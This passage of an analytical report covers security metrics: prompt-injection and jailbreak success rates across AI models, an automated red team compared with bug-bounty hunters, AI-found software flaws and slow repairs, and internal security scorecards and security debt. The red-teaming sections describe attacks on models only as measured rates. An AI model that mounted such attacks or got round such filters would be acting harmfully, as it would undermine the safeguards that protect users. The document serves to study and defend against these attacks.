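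Figures from different dates are much less safe to compare. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, cited Opus 5's July result on this benchmark as 2.0 per cent in 15 tries. By September it was 4.8 per cent. The rise does not show that Opus 5 got worse, because Anthropic had meanwhile added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to what it reported and started to include the answers of fallback models. Some older figures also contain an error. Gray Swan found that in earlier tests of Claude 5 models, runs labelled as having no written reasoning had used it, because a default setting had changed.

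Comparing developers is harder. In the September results, attackers given 15 tries succeeded 9.2 per cent of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24 and 53 per cent of the time against most others. Gray Swan ran the tests, and the paper on the public competition that supplied the attacks (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American government testing institutes, so the comparison doesn't rest only on Anthropic's word about its rivals. But Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Anthropic also leaves out models that contestants attacked directly, since attacks tailored to a model make it look worse. The results for Qwen 3.8 do not cover the scenarios with a graphical interface, where most of the successful attacks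 on Fable 5.1 happened.

The gap between Anthropic and most of its competitors is probably real, though the exact ratio is much less meaningful. The gap is large, and Gray Swan tested Claude without its dedicated prompt injection safeguards.

Each developer also runs its own tests, with different attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separate results for fixed sets of jailbreaks, jailbreaks that continue over several messages, and prompt injection. Readers cannot compare these results with Anthropic's percentages, but OpenAI's staff can compare a new model with the last one on the same test and act on the result. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted when the two models refuse high-risk requests after finding that they resisted jailbreaks less well than before. This is OpenAI's own account, but it is a direct example of an attack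 metric changing a product.

### Automated attackers and human ones

Because the attacker's strength matters so much, a developer needs to know how good its own attackers are. To find out, Anthropic compared its automated red team with bug bounty participants. The red team matched or beat the best bounty submission in all 24 pairs of a question and a filter, and took one or two days instead of weeks or months.

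The result is good evidence about speed. A company that can run a strong attack in two days can test every new version of a filter before release, which it could not do with a contest that takes months. However, the length of a bounty is a poor measure of effort, because participants may have spent only a few evenings on it.

The comparison shows much less about how safe the filters are, because the software would win whether a filter was very strong or both sides broke it easily. The 24 pairs also repeat the same 8 questions for each of three generations of filter, so they are not 24 separate pieces of evidence. Skill at two or three of the questions could account for a good part of the score.

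Anthropic's original goal was to match the "collective abilities" of all participants. The published score uses only the best human submission for each pair, so it doesn't reflect how many different jailbreaks participants found. That could matter to a defender, because blocking the best attack does not block the rest. The goal also covered chemical weapons, while the comparison covers only biological ones. Anthropic has promised a longer explanation, but its announcement does not describe the scoring method or what information the software had about the filters.

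The company wanted this tool so it could stay ahead of state-sponsored teams. Beating bounty hunters is a step towards that, but nobody has compared the tool with a state-sponsored team.

### Why a rising number of flaws can be good news

Counts of ordinary software flaws rose sharply in 2026. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026).

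The largest figures come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to let selected organisations use its Mythos models to find flaws in important software. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. Over 33,000 of the flaws were rated critical or high severity. The partners' total comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

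One programme found more flaws in four months than the whole world recorded in ten and a half months. This is possible because the public total includes only published flaws, and a company that finds a flaw in its own product can often fix it without telling anyone.

Finding more flaws in 2026 did not mean that software had become worse. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview, ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with another Claude model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities*. A Mozilla engineer told Help Net Security that each round of work had left fewer and subtler bugs, but that Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1.

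Testing a scanner on known flaws helps show whether a rising count comes from better searching or worse code. Anthropic tested how many of 1,829 flaws already published by other people its models could find again. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent and Opus 5.5 found 81.3 per cent. Suppose a company's scanner finds 40 per cent of known flaws in January and reports 80 new ones in the company's code, which suggests about 200 in total. In June a better scanner finds 80 per cent of known flaws and reports 120 new ones, which suggests about 150. The count has risen by half while the estimated total has fallen by a quarter. These estimates are rough and probably too low, since flaws that people have already found tend to be the easier ones.

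The other check is to run the same scanner on last year's code and this year's. If the count still goes up, either the code has got worse or there is more of it.

A count of flaws also doesn't show how many of them attackers exploit. Clubic reported that this share had stayed near 1.4 per cent. At a constant share, the number of exploited flaws doubles when the total doubles.

### From finding to fixing

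A known but unrepaired flaw may be more dangerous than an undiscovered one, because more people know about it. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software, the freely available code that most companies, including AI developers, build on. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, has tracked the ledger since the start. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings by 2 November, of which the ledger listed 7,349. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives the breakdown.

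| Status in the ledger on 2 November 2026 | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Valid, not yet reported | 193 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

The denominator matters here as much as it does with access to weights. The 217 fixes are 0.6 per cent of all findings, 3 per cent of the ledger and 4 per cent of the flaws reported to maintainers. Only the last is a useful measure of repair, since maintainers cannot fix flaws they have not heard about. Infosecurity Magazine wrongly describes the 4,866 open reports as almost 13 per cent of the valid flaws. They are 92 per cent of those and 13 per cent of all findings.

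Open reports are growing much faster than fixes. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixes and 2,096 open reports in early September. Two months later there were 15 more fixes and 2,770 more open reports.

Some of that gap comes from timing and bookkeeping. Finders usually keep a new flaw private for 90 days or until a patch is available, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) explains, so many of the autumn's reports were still within the normal period. Anthropic also didn't update the ledger from May until about the start of September, and a maintainer's repair doesn't appear there until someone marks it. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis that checked VulnCheck's review against Anthropic's dashboard, accepts part of the criticism and rejects part. It points out that the ledger never includes flaws that partners such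 as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch. The gap therefore describes open-source maintainers, many of whom have little time or money, and doesn't represent the whole programme.

Even so, a gap this large is hard to dismiss. In May, Anthropic named maintainers as a major bottleneck. By October, its own checking was also a bottleneck. People had reviewed about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidate flaws.

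EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that, as of November, outside experts had reviewed 6,376 candidates and found 6,009 of them valid, or 94.2 per cent. They had not reviewed about five in six candidates, and the rate may not hold for those. Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, looked at 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. One project is a small sample, and maintainers can disagree with reviewers about what counts as a vulnerability. But each false report takes a volunteer's time, which a count of findings does not include.

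In April, Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) advised people to send a report only after a human has verified it. By October the company had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. The maintainers, rather than Anthropic, must check those reports, which makes the number of reports an even poorer measure of progress.

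The gap between reported and repaired flaws can serve as a metric if it accounts for the age of the flaws. A fairer version is the share of flaws reported in one month that had been repaired 90 days later. The mean time to remediate would be misleading here because it would cover the 217 repaired flaws and ignore the 4,866 open ones.

Anthropic advises organisations to plan for ten times as many findings, and to patch internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit (a working method of attack) becoming available. It suggests first repairing flaws that attackers already use, then those with the highest estimated probability of exploitation in the next 30 days. An organisation that follows this advice could become safer even as its backlog grows, as long as the older flaws in the backlog are unlikely to be exploited.

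### Lists of agents and tools

Attack rates and backlogs cover only the systems that an organisation knows it has. Anthropic's guidance recommends a current inventory of every internet-facing host, service and programming interface, at least as accurate as what an attacker could find by scanning from outside. A security team can easily measure this by scanning its own network from outside and counting what is missing from the inventory.

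The same method should work for AI agents, although an outside scan would miss most of them because they run on employees' computers and inside other products. Login records, payments and network traffic are better places to look for unapproved tools. The inventory also needs to show what each agent can do, because a count alone would be of little use. Anthropic considers any agent exposed to prompt injection if it can both read private data and act for the user. If 60 of a company's 200 agents could do both, the useful coverage figure would be the share of those 60 that run behind probes. Adding probes to the other 140 would raise the overall percentage but do much less for security.

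## How does an internal security scorecard work?

A security scorecard is a regularly updated display of how well each team or service meets set security requirements. To build one, an organisation lists its services and their owners, chooses the requirements, collects data automatically and turns it into a score. When a service misses a requirement, the system creates a task with a deadline for the team that runs it. Managers see the results for their part of the organisation, and the organisation has to decide who else may see them.

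The most detailed public accounts of internal security scorecards come from ordinary technology companies rather than AI developers. The companies reported their own results, and none of them ran a controlled comparison.

### One file for each service

In February 2024 GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, described its Engineering Fundamentals programme, which covers availability, security and accessibility. GitHub's product consists of many services, separate programs that each do one job. Each service has a settings file, stored with its code, that lists its tier (0 to 3, based on how critical it is to the business), the team that runs it and its sponsor, a leader accountable for its health.

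GitHub has a separate scorecard for each subject. The secret scanning scorecard requires that the code contains no secrets, such as passwords or access keys, that a filter stops engineers from adding new ones, and that the scanner is on. Other scorecards deal with flaws in the code, readiness for incidents, ownership and accessibility. The software reads each service's file to work out which requirements apply to that service.

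If a team launches a service and forgets to turn on the scanner, the system finds the unmet requirement and creates an action item with a deadline. It also opens a task alongside the service's code, where the team already works. The security department doesn't have to notice the gap, find out who runs the service, or send a reminder.

The task goes to whoever the file names, so the file has to be accurate. GitHub's "durable ownership" scorecard checks that each service has an executive sponsor, a team and a chat channel where others can reach that team. GitHub reported that its services now met this requirement. It also cleared the active alerts about leaked secrets in its services' code. Some of that code was in 15-year-old repositories (stores of code), and GitHub made sure they had lasting owners.

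*Scorecarding Security*, by the security blogger ramimac (2024), compares programmes at several companies and notes that most published accounts cover this groundwork only briefly. Netflix built one tool to list its applications and rate their risk, and a separate dashboard to show teams the results. A company that starts with the dashboard will probably have many tasks that it can't assign to anyone.

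GitHub's own dashboard lists the services that fail a scorecard, sorted by tier and type. Each row in its published sample gives the service, its tier, the scorecard it fails, the executive sponsor's name and the team. Executives can filter the list to see only their own teams. Without the sponsor and team names, managers could each assume that someone else was handling the failure.

The programme also needs staff. At GitHub, a senior leader provides resources, an engineering leader oversees security as a whole, and a "scorecard champion" adds, updates and retires requirements. Each department has a delegate who works with service owners to add the tasks to their plans. GitHub sets goals every quarter and tracks them weekly. GitHub's account explains how a scorecard works but gives little evidence of how much one achieves, because it has no figures for how many services failed before or after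 the programme began.

### Collecting the data

Twilio built its dashboards from the flaws it already logged in Jira, a task-tracking program. The security team added fields for the business unit, the source of the finding and the type of flaw. Twilio wrote a program that regularly copied these records, put them in a uniform format and sent them to a spreadsheet, which fed the charts. Each audience got its own page of the same dashboard. The security team also tracked the development stage at which it found each flaw, and used this to move more of its searching to design and coding.

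Twilio saw spikes after connecting each new scanner. A simple remedy is to show a new scanner's findings as a separate line for the first few months, so that the old trend stays readable.

Competition between teams to fix the most flaws, which Twilio called healthy, favours teams with more flaws to fix. A team that starts with 100 flaws can close 30, while a team that starts with five cannot, even if it is more careful.

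Large companies have to combine security findings from many sources. Engineers at GitHub used to receive findings from different security groups in different ways, and some findings updated automatically while others needed manual work. GitHub replaced these with one system that takes in results from its bug bounty, code scanner and other tools, converts them to one format and merges duplicates. GitHub's *Scaling vulnerability management across thousands of services* reports that the system had processed over 150 million findings since its introduction the year before. Software analyses every finding, and people review one only when necessary.

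Google, an AI developer, collects security data from its web traffic. Requests to its websites pass through a shared layer of computers before they reach a particular service, and this layer records security-related details. Many web defences are visible in a service's reply, such as an instruction that stops other sites from embedding the page. Google's own software can add details that a reply would not normally contain, such as whether the service checked the user's permissions. The shared layer records these and removes them before the reply leaves Google. *Security Signals*, by Spagnuolo, Dworken and colleagues, describes how this covers more than 8,000 web services without any work by most of the teams that run them. New services appear in the data automatically.

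The system usually records 1 per cent of outside traffic. At that rate, a page with 100 requests a day has about a 63 per cent chance of appearing in a given day's sample, so Google raises the rate for services with little traffic. The system also records 10 per cent of employees' traffic, which covers internal tools and unreleased products.

Google combines these records with a list of who owns what. Goryczka and Spagnuolo's slides, *Security Signals*, describe three uses of the system. It files bugs with the responsible team when confidence in a finding is high. Product engineers without security training can use a web portal to get advice that fits the software they use, and executives get a dashboard of overall progress.

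### Turning results into a score

At GitHub, a service either passes or fails each scorecard. Other systems combine many checks into one number, so they need a rule for how much each check counts.

*OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022), a study of a free tool that rates open-source projects, describes how the tool calculates its scores. At the time, the tool ran 18 checks and gave each a result from 0 to 10. The overall score was the average of these results, with weights of 10 for checks on critical risks, 7.5 for high risks, 5 for medium risks and 2.5 for low risks.

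Suppose a project takes only four checks, one at each risk level, and gets full marks on three. If it scores zero on the low-risk check, its overall score is (100 + 75 + 50) ÷ 25 = 9.0. If it scores zero on the critical check instead, the score is (75 + 50 + 25) ÷ 25 = 6.0. The weights therefore direct attention to the critical check, although a reader who sees only "6.0" can't tell which check failed. Anthropic recommends this tool for checking the open-source software an organisation depends on, partly because it helps identify unmaintained projects.

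Chime, an American financial-technology company, had about 60 software engineers for every security engineer, too many for the security team to approach one by one. Chime's *Monocle* describes an internal app that gives every code repository a letter grade each night. The grade is based on 14 factors, such as whether the repository uses approved base images (the standard starting files for a program's environment). More important factors carry more points, and the app shows teams how to earn them.

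The grade appears as a badge on the front page of every production repository, meaning one whose code serves customers. Engineers who see a grade below A+ can click through to the instructions. If a repository's score falls below 80 per cent, the app immediately sends advice to the team's chat channel, which security staff join automatically. Leaders see each team's median score, the services with low grades, and a list of flaws with their ages.

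Chime reported that almost all of its production repositories had reached a B (80 per cent) or better. The most eager teams fixed problems almost at once, and others usually did so within days. This is a good result for coverage, but Chime did not compare its teams with similar ones that had no grades, or say whether attackers succeeded less often.

Scores like Chime's are hard to compare over time because the list of factors grows. A repository with 85 of 100 points has a B. If the security team adds a factor worth 10 points and the repository fails it, the score drops to 85/110, or 77 per cent, which triggers the alert even though the code has not changed. Chime's teams may well accept this, since the alert includes a way to earn the points back. But a manager comparing this year's median with last year's needs to know which factors the security team added in between.

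Other companies score more things or use simpler displays. According to ramimac, Atlassian, which makes Jira, scores its products on factors including current flaws, training coverage and recent security incidents. Postman, which makes tools that help programmers connect software, uses a red, yellow and green display. Its system traces every running service to its source code and owning team, then uses those links to assign the findings.

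### From a reminder to a block

A company can use a scorecard to remind teams about a requirement or to enforce it. GitHub expected some of its scorecards to become technical controls eventually. Any failure would then count as an incident, and the system might block new releases of the service until the team fixed the problem. GitHub's parent company, Microsoft, has a similar aim. Its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) describes controls that are "standardized, measured, and enforced across services".

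De Leon's *Product Security Scorecards* describes how Postman came to block code changes that would add known flaws from third-party code. At first, a scanner only warned engineers about such changes, while the security team looked for false alarms and adjusted the rules. The security team then tried blocking the changes with a few teams before doing so across the company. The scorecard showed each type of flaw beside the control that would prevent it, which De Leon says made it much easier to get engineering managers to agree. Some teams even asked why the security staff had not been chasing them about flaws in the code that their third-party code used.

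When an engineer at Chime merges a change that breaks a security rule, the system lets it through, creates a ticket and tells the team and the security engineer on call. Chime chose not to block these changes because the scanner might be down when someone needs to repair a broken service. Chime's *Mitigating Risky Pull Requests with Monocle Risk Advisor (Part 2)* reports 81 such tickets since late 2021. Teams fixed 48 of them within one business day, and service owners closed the other 33 as low risk. Chime had about 70 services and was seeing around three tickets a month.

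About four in ten tickets therefore ended with the owner judging that the risk was small. The owners may often have been right, but they were also the people who would have had to do the work. Blocking changes avoids this problem, but it also stops some that are harmless or urgent. It suits checks that rarely raise false alarms, as long as people can bypass them in an emergency and the bypass is recorded.

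### Why the average repair time misleads

Most companies set a deadline for fixing each flaw based on its severity, as DigitalOcean, a cloud-computing company, used to do. Kalfus and Lisko, who worked on its security programme, describe how the security team would tell another team about a flaw and its deadline, then repeatedly ask whether the work was finished. Sometimes the team had fixed the flaw weeks before without telling anyone, so the figures were wrong. Some developers also dropped planned work to fix minor flaws. Their managers got tired of the interruptions, and the security team found it harder to get attention for serious problems.

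DigitalOcean considered reporting the mean time to remediate (MTTR) instead and rejected it. A team with a poor average and no open flaws can do nothing to improve the figure. If the average covers only the last few months, the team has to wait for the bad months to drop out. The average also gives a minor flaw the same weight as a severe one, so the easiest way to improve it is to close several minor flaws quickly.

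Suppose a team has fixed ten flaws this year. Those flaws were open for a total of 600 days, so the team's MTTR is 60 days. It still has one severe flaw that has been open for 90 days and nine minor ones that have been open for five. Today the team has time to fix either the severe flaw or all nine minor ones.

If the team closes the nine minor flaws, its MTTR falls from 60 days to (600 + 9 × 5) ÷ 19, or about 34 days. If it fixes the severe flaw instead, its MTTR rises to (600 + 90) ÷ 11, or about 63 days. An open flaw doesn't affect MTTR however old it is, so the team could leave the severe flaw open for another year without any penalty.

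Separate averages for severe and minor flaws would help, because the nine quick fixes could no longer hide a slow one. But the averages would still leave out the open severe flaw until the team fixed it. MTTR describes past repairs well enough, but it is a poor guide to what a team should do next. Twilio's metrics include both MTTR and the number of open flaws past their deadline.

### Security debt

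DigitalOcean's replacement was security debt, a score that grows for each day a flaw stays open past its expected repair time. The company took the formula from Segment, a customer-data company that Twilio owns. Ellett (2022), in *Embracing Risk Responsibly*, presented Segment's approach as a response to missed deadlines and an ever-growing pile of exceptions. Some writers use the term more loosely, and ISACA's *Security Debt* applies it to the accumulated risk from old systems, postponed repairs and underfunded programmes. DigitalOcean's version is a number that anyone can calculate:

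*D* = *w* × max(0, *t* − *T*)

Here *D* is the debt from one flaw, *w* is a weight for its severity, *t* is the number of days it has been open, and *T* is the expected repair time for flaws of that severity. The "max" keeps debt from going below zero, so a team cannot use early repairs to offset a late one. A team's total debt is the sum over its open flaws.

Suppose a severe flaw has a weight of 10 and an expected repair time of 30 days, and a minor flaw has a weight of 1 and an expected repair time of 90 days. (These numbers are invented, and DigitalOcean chose its own.) The severe flaw in the example above is 90 days old, so its debt is 10 × (90 − 30) = 600. The nine minor flaws are only five days old, so they have no debt.

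| What the team does today | MTTR afterwards | Security debt afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 days | 600 |
| Closes the nine minor flaws | 34 days | 600 |
| Fixes the severe flaw | 63 days | 0 |

The debt score rewards teams for making the choice a security team would want. If a team puts off the severe flaw for another week, its debt rises to 670, while its MTTR does not change. A team with a high debt score can always lower it, because the score depends only on flaws that are still open.

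Ranking flaws by debt can briefly put a minor flaw ahead of a severe one. A severe flaw five days late has a debt of 50, and a minor one 60 days late has a debt of 60, so an engineer who starts with the largest debt would fix the minor one first. Two days later the order reverses, because the severe flaw's debt has grown to 70 and the minor one's to only 62.

A more serious limitation is that debt stays at zero throughout the expected repair time. This was more reasonable when attackers needed weeks to turn a published flaw into a working attack. In the example, a flaw with an exploit available from its first day would still show no debt on day 30. If *T* were one day for such flaws, in line with Anthropic's 24-hour advice for internet-facing applications, the debt on day 30 would be 290. The formula can account for faster attackers, but only if somebody keeps the repair times up to date.

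### Thresholds instead of deadlines

DigitalOcean agreed a debt threshold with each line of business, taking into account how critical and sensitive its products were. A dashboard shows each team's debt as a bar against the threshold. Managers can open the bar to see which flaws contribute most, and they decide when to schedule the work. Before the launch, the security team spent two quarters talking to the teams that would get a score, including those with little debt.

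A team over its threshold needs to act soon, while a team below it can schedule the work more freely. The company can also move a threshold. After a series of outages in a service, for example, the company could lower the threshold because it trusts the team's judgement less, or raise it to give the team time for other repairs. Kalfus and Lisko say there is no single right answer.

The main company-wide figure is the share of teams within their thresholds. DigitalOcean set a target of 75 per cent at launch, reached 77 per cent two weeks later, and raised the target to 80 per cent. It hopes eventually to reach the mid-90s. Kalfus and Lisko don't give the share on the first day, so the 77 per cent doesn't show how much the new system improved things. The figure also depends on the thresholds, since looser ones would have raised it without any repairs.

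The company's first goal was to fix important flaws faster than it had with deadlines, but the published account gives no repair times from before or after the change. According to the account, teams now deal with flaws without reminders, and another part of the company has introduced an "availability debt" score for outages. This copying suggests that managers found the method useful, but it is not evidence that the systems became harder to attack.

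The approach may also need larger teams or stricter priorities as AI tools find more flaws. Anthropic advises organisations to plan for a tenfold rise in findings. If that happened and repair capacity stayed the same, almost every team could exceed a threshold set when there were fewer findings, and the dashboard would no longer show managers where to look first.

### Exceptions and access

Every scorecard needs a way to deal with flaws that a team can't or won't fix yet. GitHub has exceptions for false alarms, extra time and risk acceptances, which are recorded decisions to leave a flaw unfixed for a time. It used to keep these exceptions in text files, which put off staff who didn't work with such files and made reporting difficult. It now keeps them in the same system as the findings.

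GitHub engineers request an exception in the same form as a proposed code change. The system chooses the approvers based on the type of exception and the level of risk, so that the right people know what risk the business is taking. For long repairs, the service owner reports each month whether the work is on track. A manager who takes over a service can see from the list of exceptions which problems come with it. How an organisation counts exceptions also matters, and Segment adopted security debt partly because risk acceptances had made its count of missed deadlines less useful.

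GitHub lets employees see only findings about the services they are responsible for, and restricts the most sensitive findings to a very small group, because a list of unfixed flaws would help an attacker. Postman's scorecards follow the structure of its engineering organisation, so anyone from the engineer with one small service to the head of engineering can view the health of their own services. At Chime, anyone who opens a repository can see its grade.

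A company can show grades widely and limit the details of each flaw to the people who need them. That arrangement seems best for an AI developer that worries about insiders, although even a grade could reveal too much about the few systems that hold model weights. An employee who wanted to steal a model would learn from the grades which of those systems had weak security.

### What an AI developer's scorecard would contain

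An AI developer could give each system that handles weights, training data or agents a settings file like GitHub's, with a tier and an owner. A cluster that holds a leading model's weights would go in the most critical tier, which has the strictest requirements. Assigning each indicator to a team that can change it is harder. The table sketches one possible assignment and does not describe any company's practice.

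| Indicator | Who could act on it | The likely task |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that can read weights but have not done so for 90 days | The team that runs weight storage | Remove the access |
| Exceptions to security controls past their end date | The team that asked for the exception | End it or apply again |
| Routes out of the network with no data limit | The team that runs each route | Set a limit |
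| Agents that can read private data and act for users, but have no probes | The team that runs each agent | Add probes or remove a permission |
| Overdue software flaws | The team that runs the service | Fix and deploy |
| Share of agent activity that a monitor checks | The monitoring team, with the teams whose agents leave no record | Connect the missing records |
| Attack success rate | The teams that train the model and build its filters | Change the training or the filters |
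| RAND security level | Executives | Fund many projects at once |

Access to model weights, exceptions and software flaws fit GitHub's method well, because each failure belongs to one team that can fix it in days. The debt formula could also apply to access. Suppose a company expects the storage team to remove unused accounts within 90 days and gives that expectation a weight of 1. If 260 unused accounts were past the deadline, the team's debt would grow by 260 every day until it removed some of them.

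Responsibility for limits on outgoing data is harder to assign, because every team could keep to the limit on its own route while the sum of the limits was still too high. The total needs an owner senior enough to make a team reduce its limit.

Attack success rates are also poorly suited to a scorecard that updates nightly. A team that builds a product on top of a model usually can't retrain the model, though it can limit what its agent is allowed to do. The rate depends on the attacker too, so switching to a stronger attack tool would cause a spike like the ones Twilio saw when it added a scanner, but much bigger. A useful scorecard would therefore list the attack tool's version and compare models only when they were tested with the same version.

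Nobody below the executives can do much alone about a RAND level, so it belongs on the board's page, next to the projects that would raise it.

### What AI developers have described

No AI developer appears to have published a description of a scorecard that shows each team its figures for weight access, attacks on models or similar indicators. The closest account is OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* (2026), which describes many of the processes such a scorecard would rely on. More than 250 people took part in a company-wide search for flaws across over 100 service areas, and they closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day.

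OpenAI had to build its inventory while fixing flaws. At first, staff looked up each system's owner by hand. The company then turned its service and ownership records into a form that its AI agents could use to send findings to teams, while people handled unclear cases. The share of findings with an accepted owner rose to 90.6 per cent, which would still leave a noticeable gap in a scorecard.

The agents identified 37 per cent of findings as duplicates. A raw count on a dashboard would have overstated the number of separate flaws by almost 60 per cent. OpenAI paused the delivery of findings to teams until it got better at removing duplicates. It also tried to reproduce flaws in running software, and reported a false-positive rate of 0.81 per cent after this step.

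Follow-up checks showed that some patches engineers had merged into the code had not reached every machine. A scorecard that closes a task when someone merges a patch would show the flaw as fixed while attackers could still use it. OpenAI expanded its checks on deployed fixes, but did not let the system reopen tasks automatically while the company worked out how to allow for normal deployment delays.

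OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* advises other organisations to name an executive sponsor and to measure five things: coverage, the quality of findings, handoffs to owners, verified repairs, and human effort and cost. These measures describe how well the repair process works as a whole. OpenAI does not say whether individual teams see their own results or how they compare with others. OpenAI's president, Brockman, wrote *The Defender's Window* after the company's models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In it, he calls producing more findings that need human checking an "anti-goal". The stated aim is to shorten the path from finding a flaw to safely deploying the fix, which is close to what DigitalOcean wanted from its debt score.

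Google has such a scorecard, with automatic tasks, a portal for engineers and a dashboard for executives, but it measures web services. Goryczka and Spagnuolo's slides list the AI properties of web addresses among the things the system can now display, but don't name those properties or show whether teams get tasks based on them.

Anthropic's published goals are for the whole company. In one of them, it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements across many areas by July 2027. In May 2026, the company moved the deadline for its more experimental security projects from 15 May to 30 September so that the same people could work on that list. It said it expected greater safety benefits from this order. Its leaders could see the whole list when they made this choice between two security goals. A team-level scorecard is meant to lead engineers to make the same sort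 of decision, though they usually have to weigh security against new features.

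## Does showing teams their security numbers change what they do?

Showing teams their security numbers sometimes changes what they do, but less reliably than companies with scorecards suggest. In controlled studies, emailing an organisation about a weakness has often changed little. In one large experiment, a public ranking cut spam from the worst offenders by about a quarter. Nearly all of these studies compare separate organisations, and none tests a scorecard that a company shows to its own teams.

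### Four possible mechanisms

A scorecard can influence a team in several ways at once. Suppose a team's page shows that one of its servers runs an outdated program. The team may update the program because it had not known about the problem, because the page ranks the team 38th out of 40, or because its vice-president reads the same page. The page may also make the update easier by listing the server, the version to install and the command to run, which reduces an afternoon of investigation to ten minutes' work.

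Each explanation favours a different design. If teams don't know about their flaws, a private list of them is enough, and a ranking adds only embarrassment. If teams respond to attention from senior people, the company needs executives who read the page. If teams know about their flaws but find repairs too laborious, the company should spend its money on instructions and automatic patches.

An experiment could separate these by assigning teams at random to groups whose pages differ in only one respect.

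| Group | What its teams see | What the group shows |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | How many flaws teams fix anyway |
| B | A list of their own flaws | Compared with A, the effect of learning about a flaw |
| C | The list and their rank among other teams | Compared with B, the effect of peer comparison |
| D | The list, which their executive also sees | Compared with B, the effect of being watched |
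| E | The list and exact repair steps | Compared with B, the effect of being told what to do |

Giving some teams a full scorecard and others nothing could show whether scorecards work, but not why. Keeping the groups apart is also hard. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) describes a study in which the control companies learned of their flaws only at the end. Advertising companies do business with one another, so a control company that learned of its flaws early might have pressed its partners to act. Teams in one company share managers and chat channels, so news of a ranking would spread even faster.

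### Why company accounts cannot settle the question

Chime, Twilio and DigitalOcean reported that teams dealt with flaws more readily once they could see their own figures. None of the three companies compared these teams with teams that saw no figures, and flaws often disappear even when teams get no report.

Vallet and Monnier (2026), in *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector*, scanned 129 shipping companies, ports and related organisations in March 2026, sent private reports about 43 of their domains, and scanned again in November. Of the critical and high-severity findings they could recheck, 52 per cent had gone where they had sent a report and 54 per cent had gone where they had not. Without this comparison, the 52 per cent would have looked like a benefit of the reports. The groups were small (44 and 35 findings, respectively) and not random, and some organisations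 counted as unreported may have received a report, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

Companies also tend to change several things together. A firm that launches a scorecard has often just hired security staff, bought a scanner and got its executives interested. DigitalOcean's long talks with its teams before the launch may have helped as much as the dashboard did. Timing can also make a programme look more effective than it is. If a company starts one when its backlog is unusually bad, the backlog may well have shrunk anyway.

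Selective publication can also make dashboards look more effective than they are. Suppose 100 companies introduce dashboards that have no effect, and for unrelated reasons the backlog falls at 50 of them and rises at the other 50. If only satisfied companies publish, readers will find up to 50 successes and no failures. Le (2026) acknowledges this kind of selection in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, a review of 151 works that would miss a common practice if nobody had written it up. Le also cites an early paper on why security research inside firms was so scarce, whose main result was a failed attempt to collect the data.

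### Telling owners about a flaw

The best-controlled evidence on whether telling people about a flaw leads them to fix it comes from notification studies. Researchers scan the internet for a weakness, tell some owners of affected systems, and scan again later. The results vary widely, and *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues on the Internet* (Maass, Pridöhl and colleagues, 2021) describes them as inconclusive in many areas.

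Some notifications clearly work. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) studied PDF files that criminals had placed on other people's websites to lure visitors. Researchers notified the organisations hosting some of the files and withheld notices for the rest. About 29.6 per cent of the files in the notified group went offline, against 6.1 per cent in the control group, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Vallet and Monnier also cite a study of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software that became public in 2014. In that study, notified operators patched faster than a control group. Other studies they cite had weaker results. Messages to direct contacts helped but repeated notices did not, and emails to website owners reached few of them.

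The largest trial on network operators found no effect. Lone, Frik and colleagues (2022), in *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators*, studied 2,320 operators in 118 countries whose networks let out traffic with a false sender address. Attackers use such traffic to flood victims while hiding its source. Operators can prevent this by setting their routers to check the address. The researchers randomly assigned operators or whole countries to a control group or one of eight treatments. They wrote to them in October 2020, wrote again in December to those who had not fixed the problem, and tracked them until the end of February.

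The treatments match several of the mechanisms above. Some operators got a private email with an explanation and advice. Others also read, as a peer comparison, that 75 per cent of the world's operators already made the check. In some countries the message went to a mailing list where other operators could see which networks had the problem. Some messages went through national computer emergency teams, and in Brazil one such trusted organisation wrote to operators itself.

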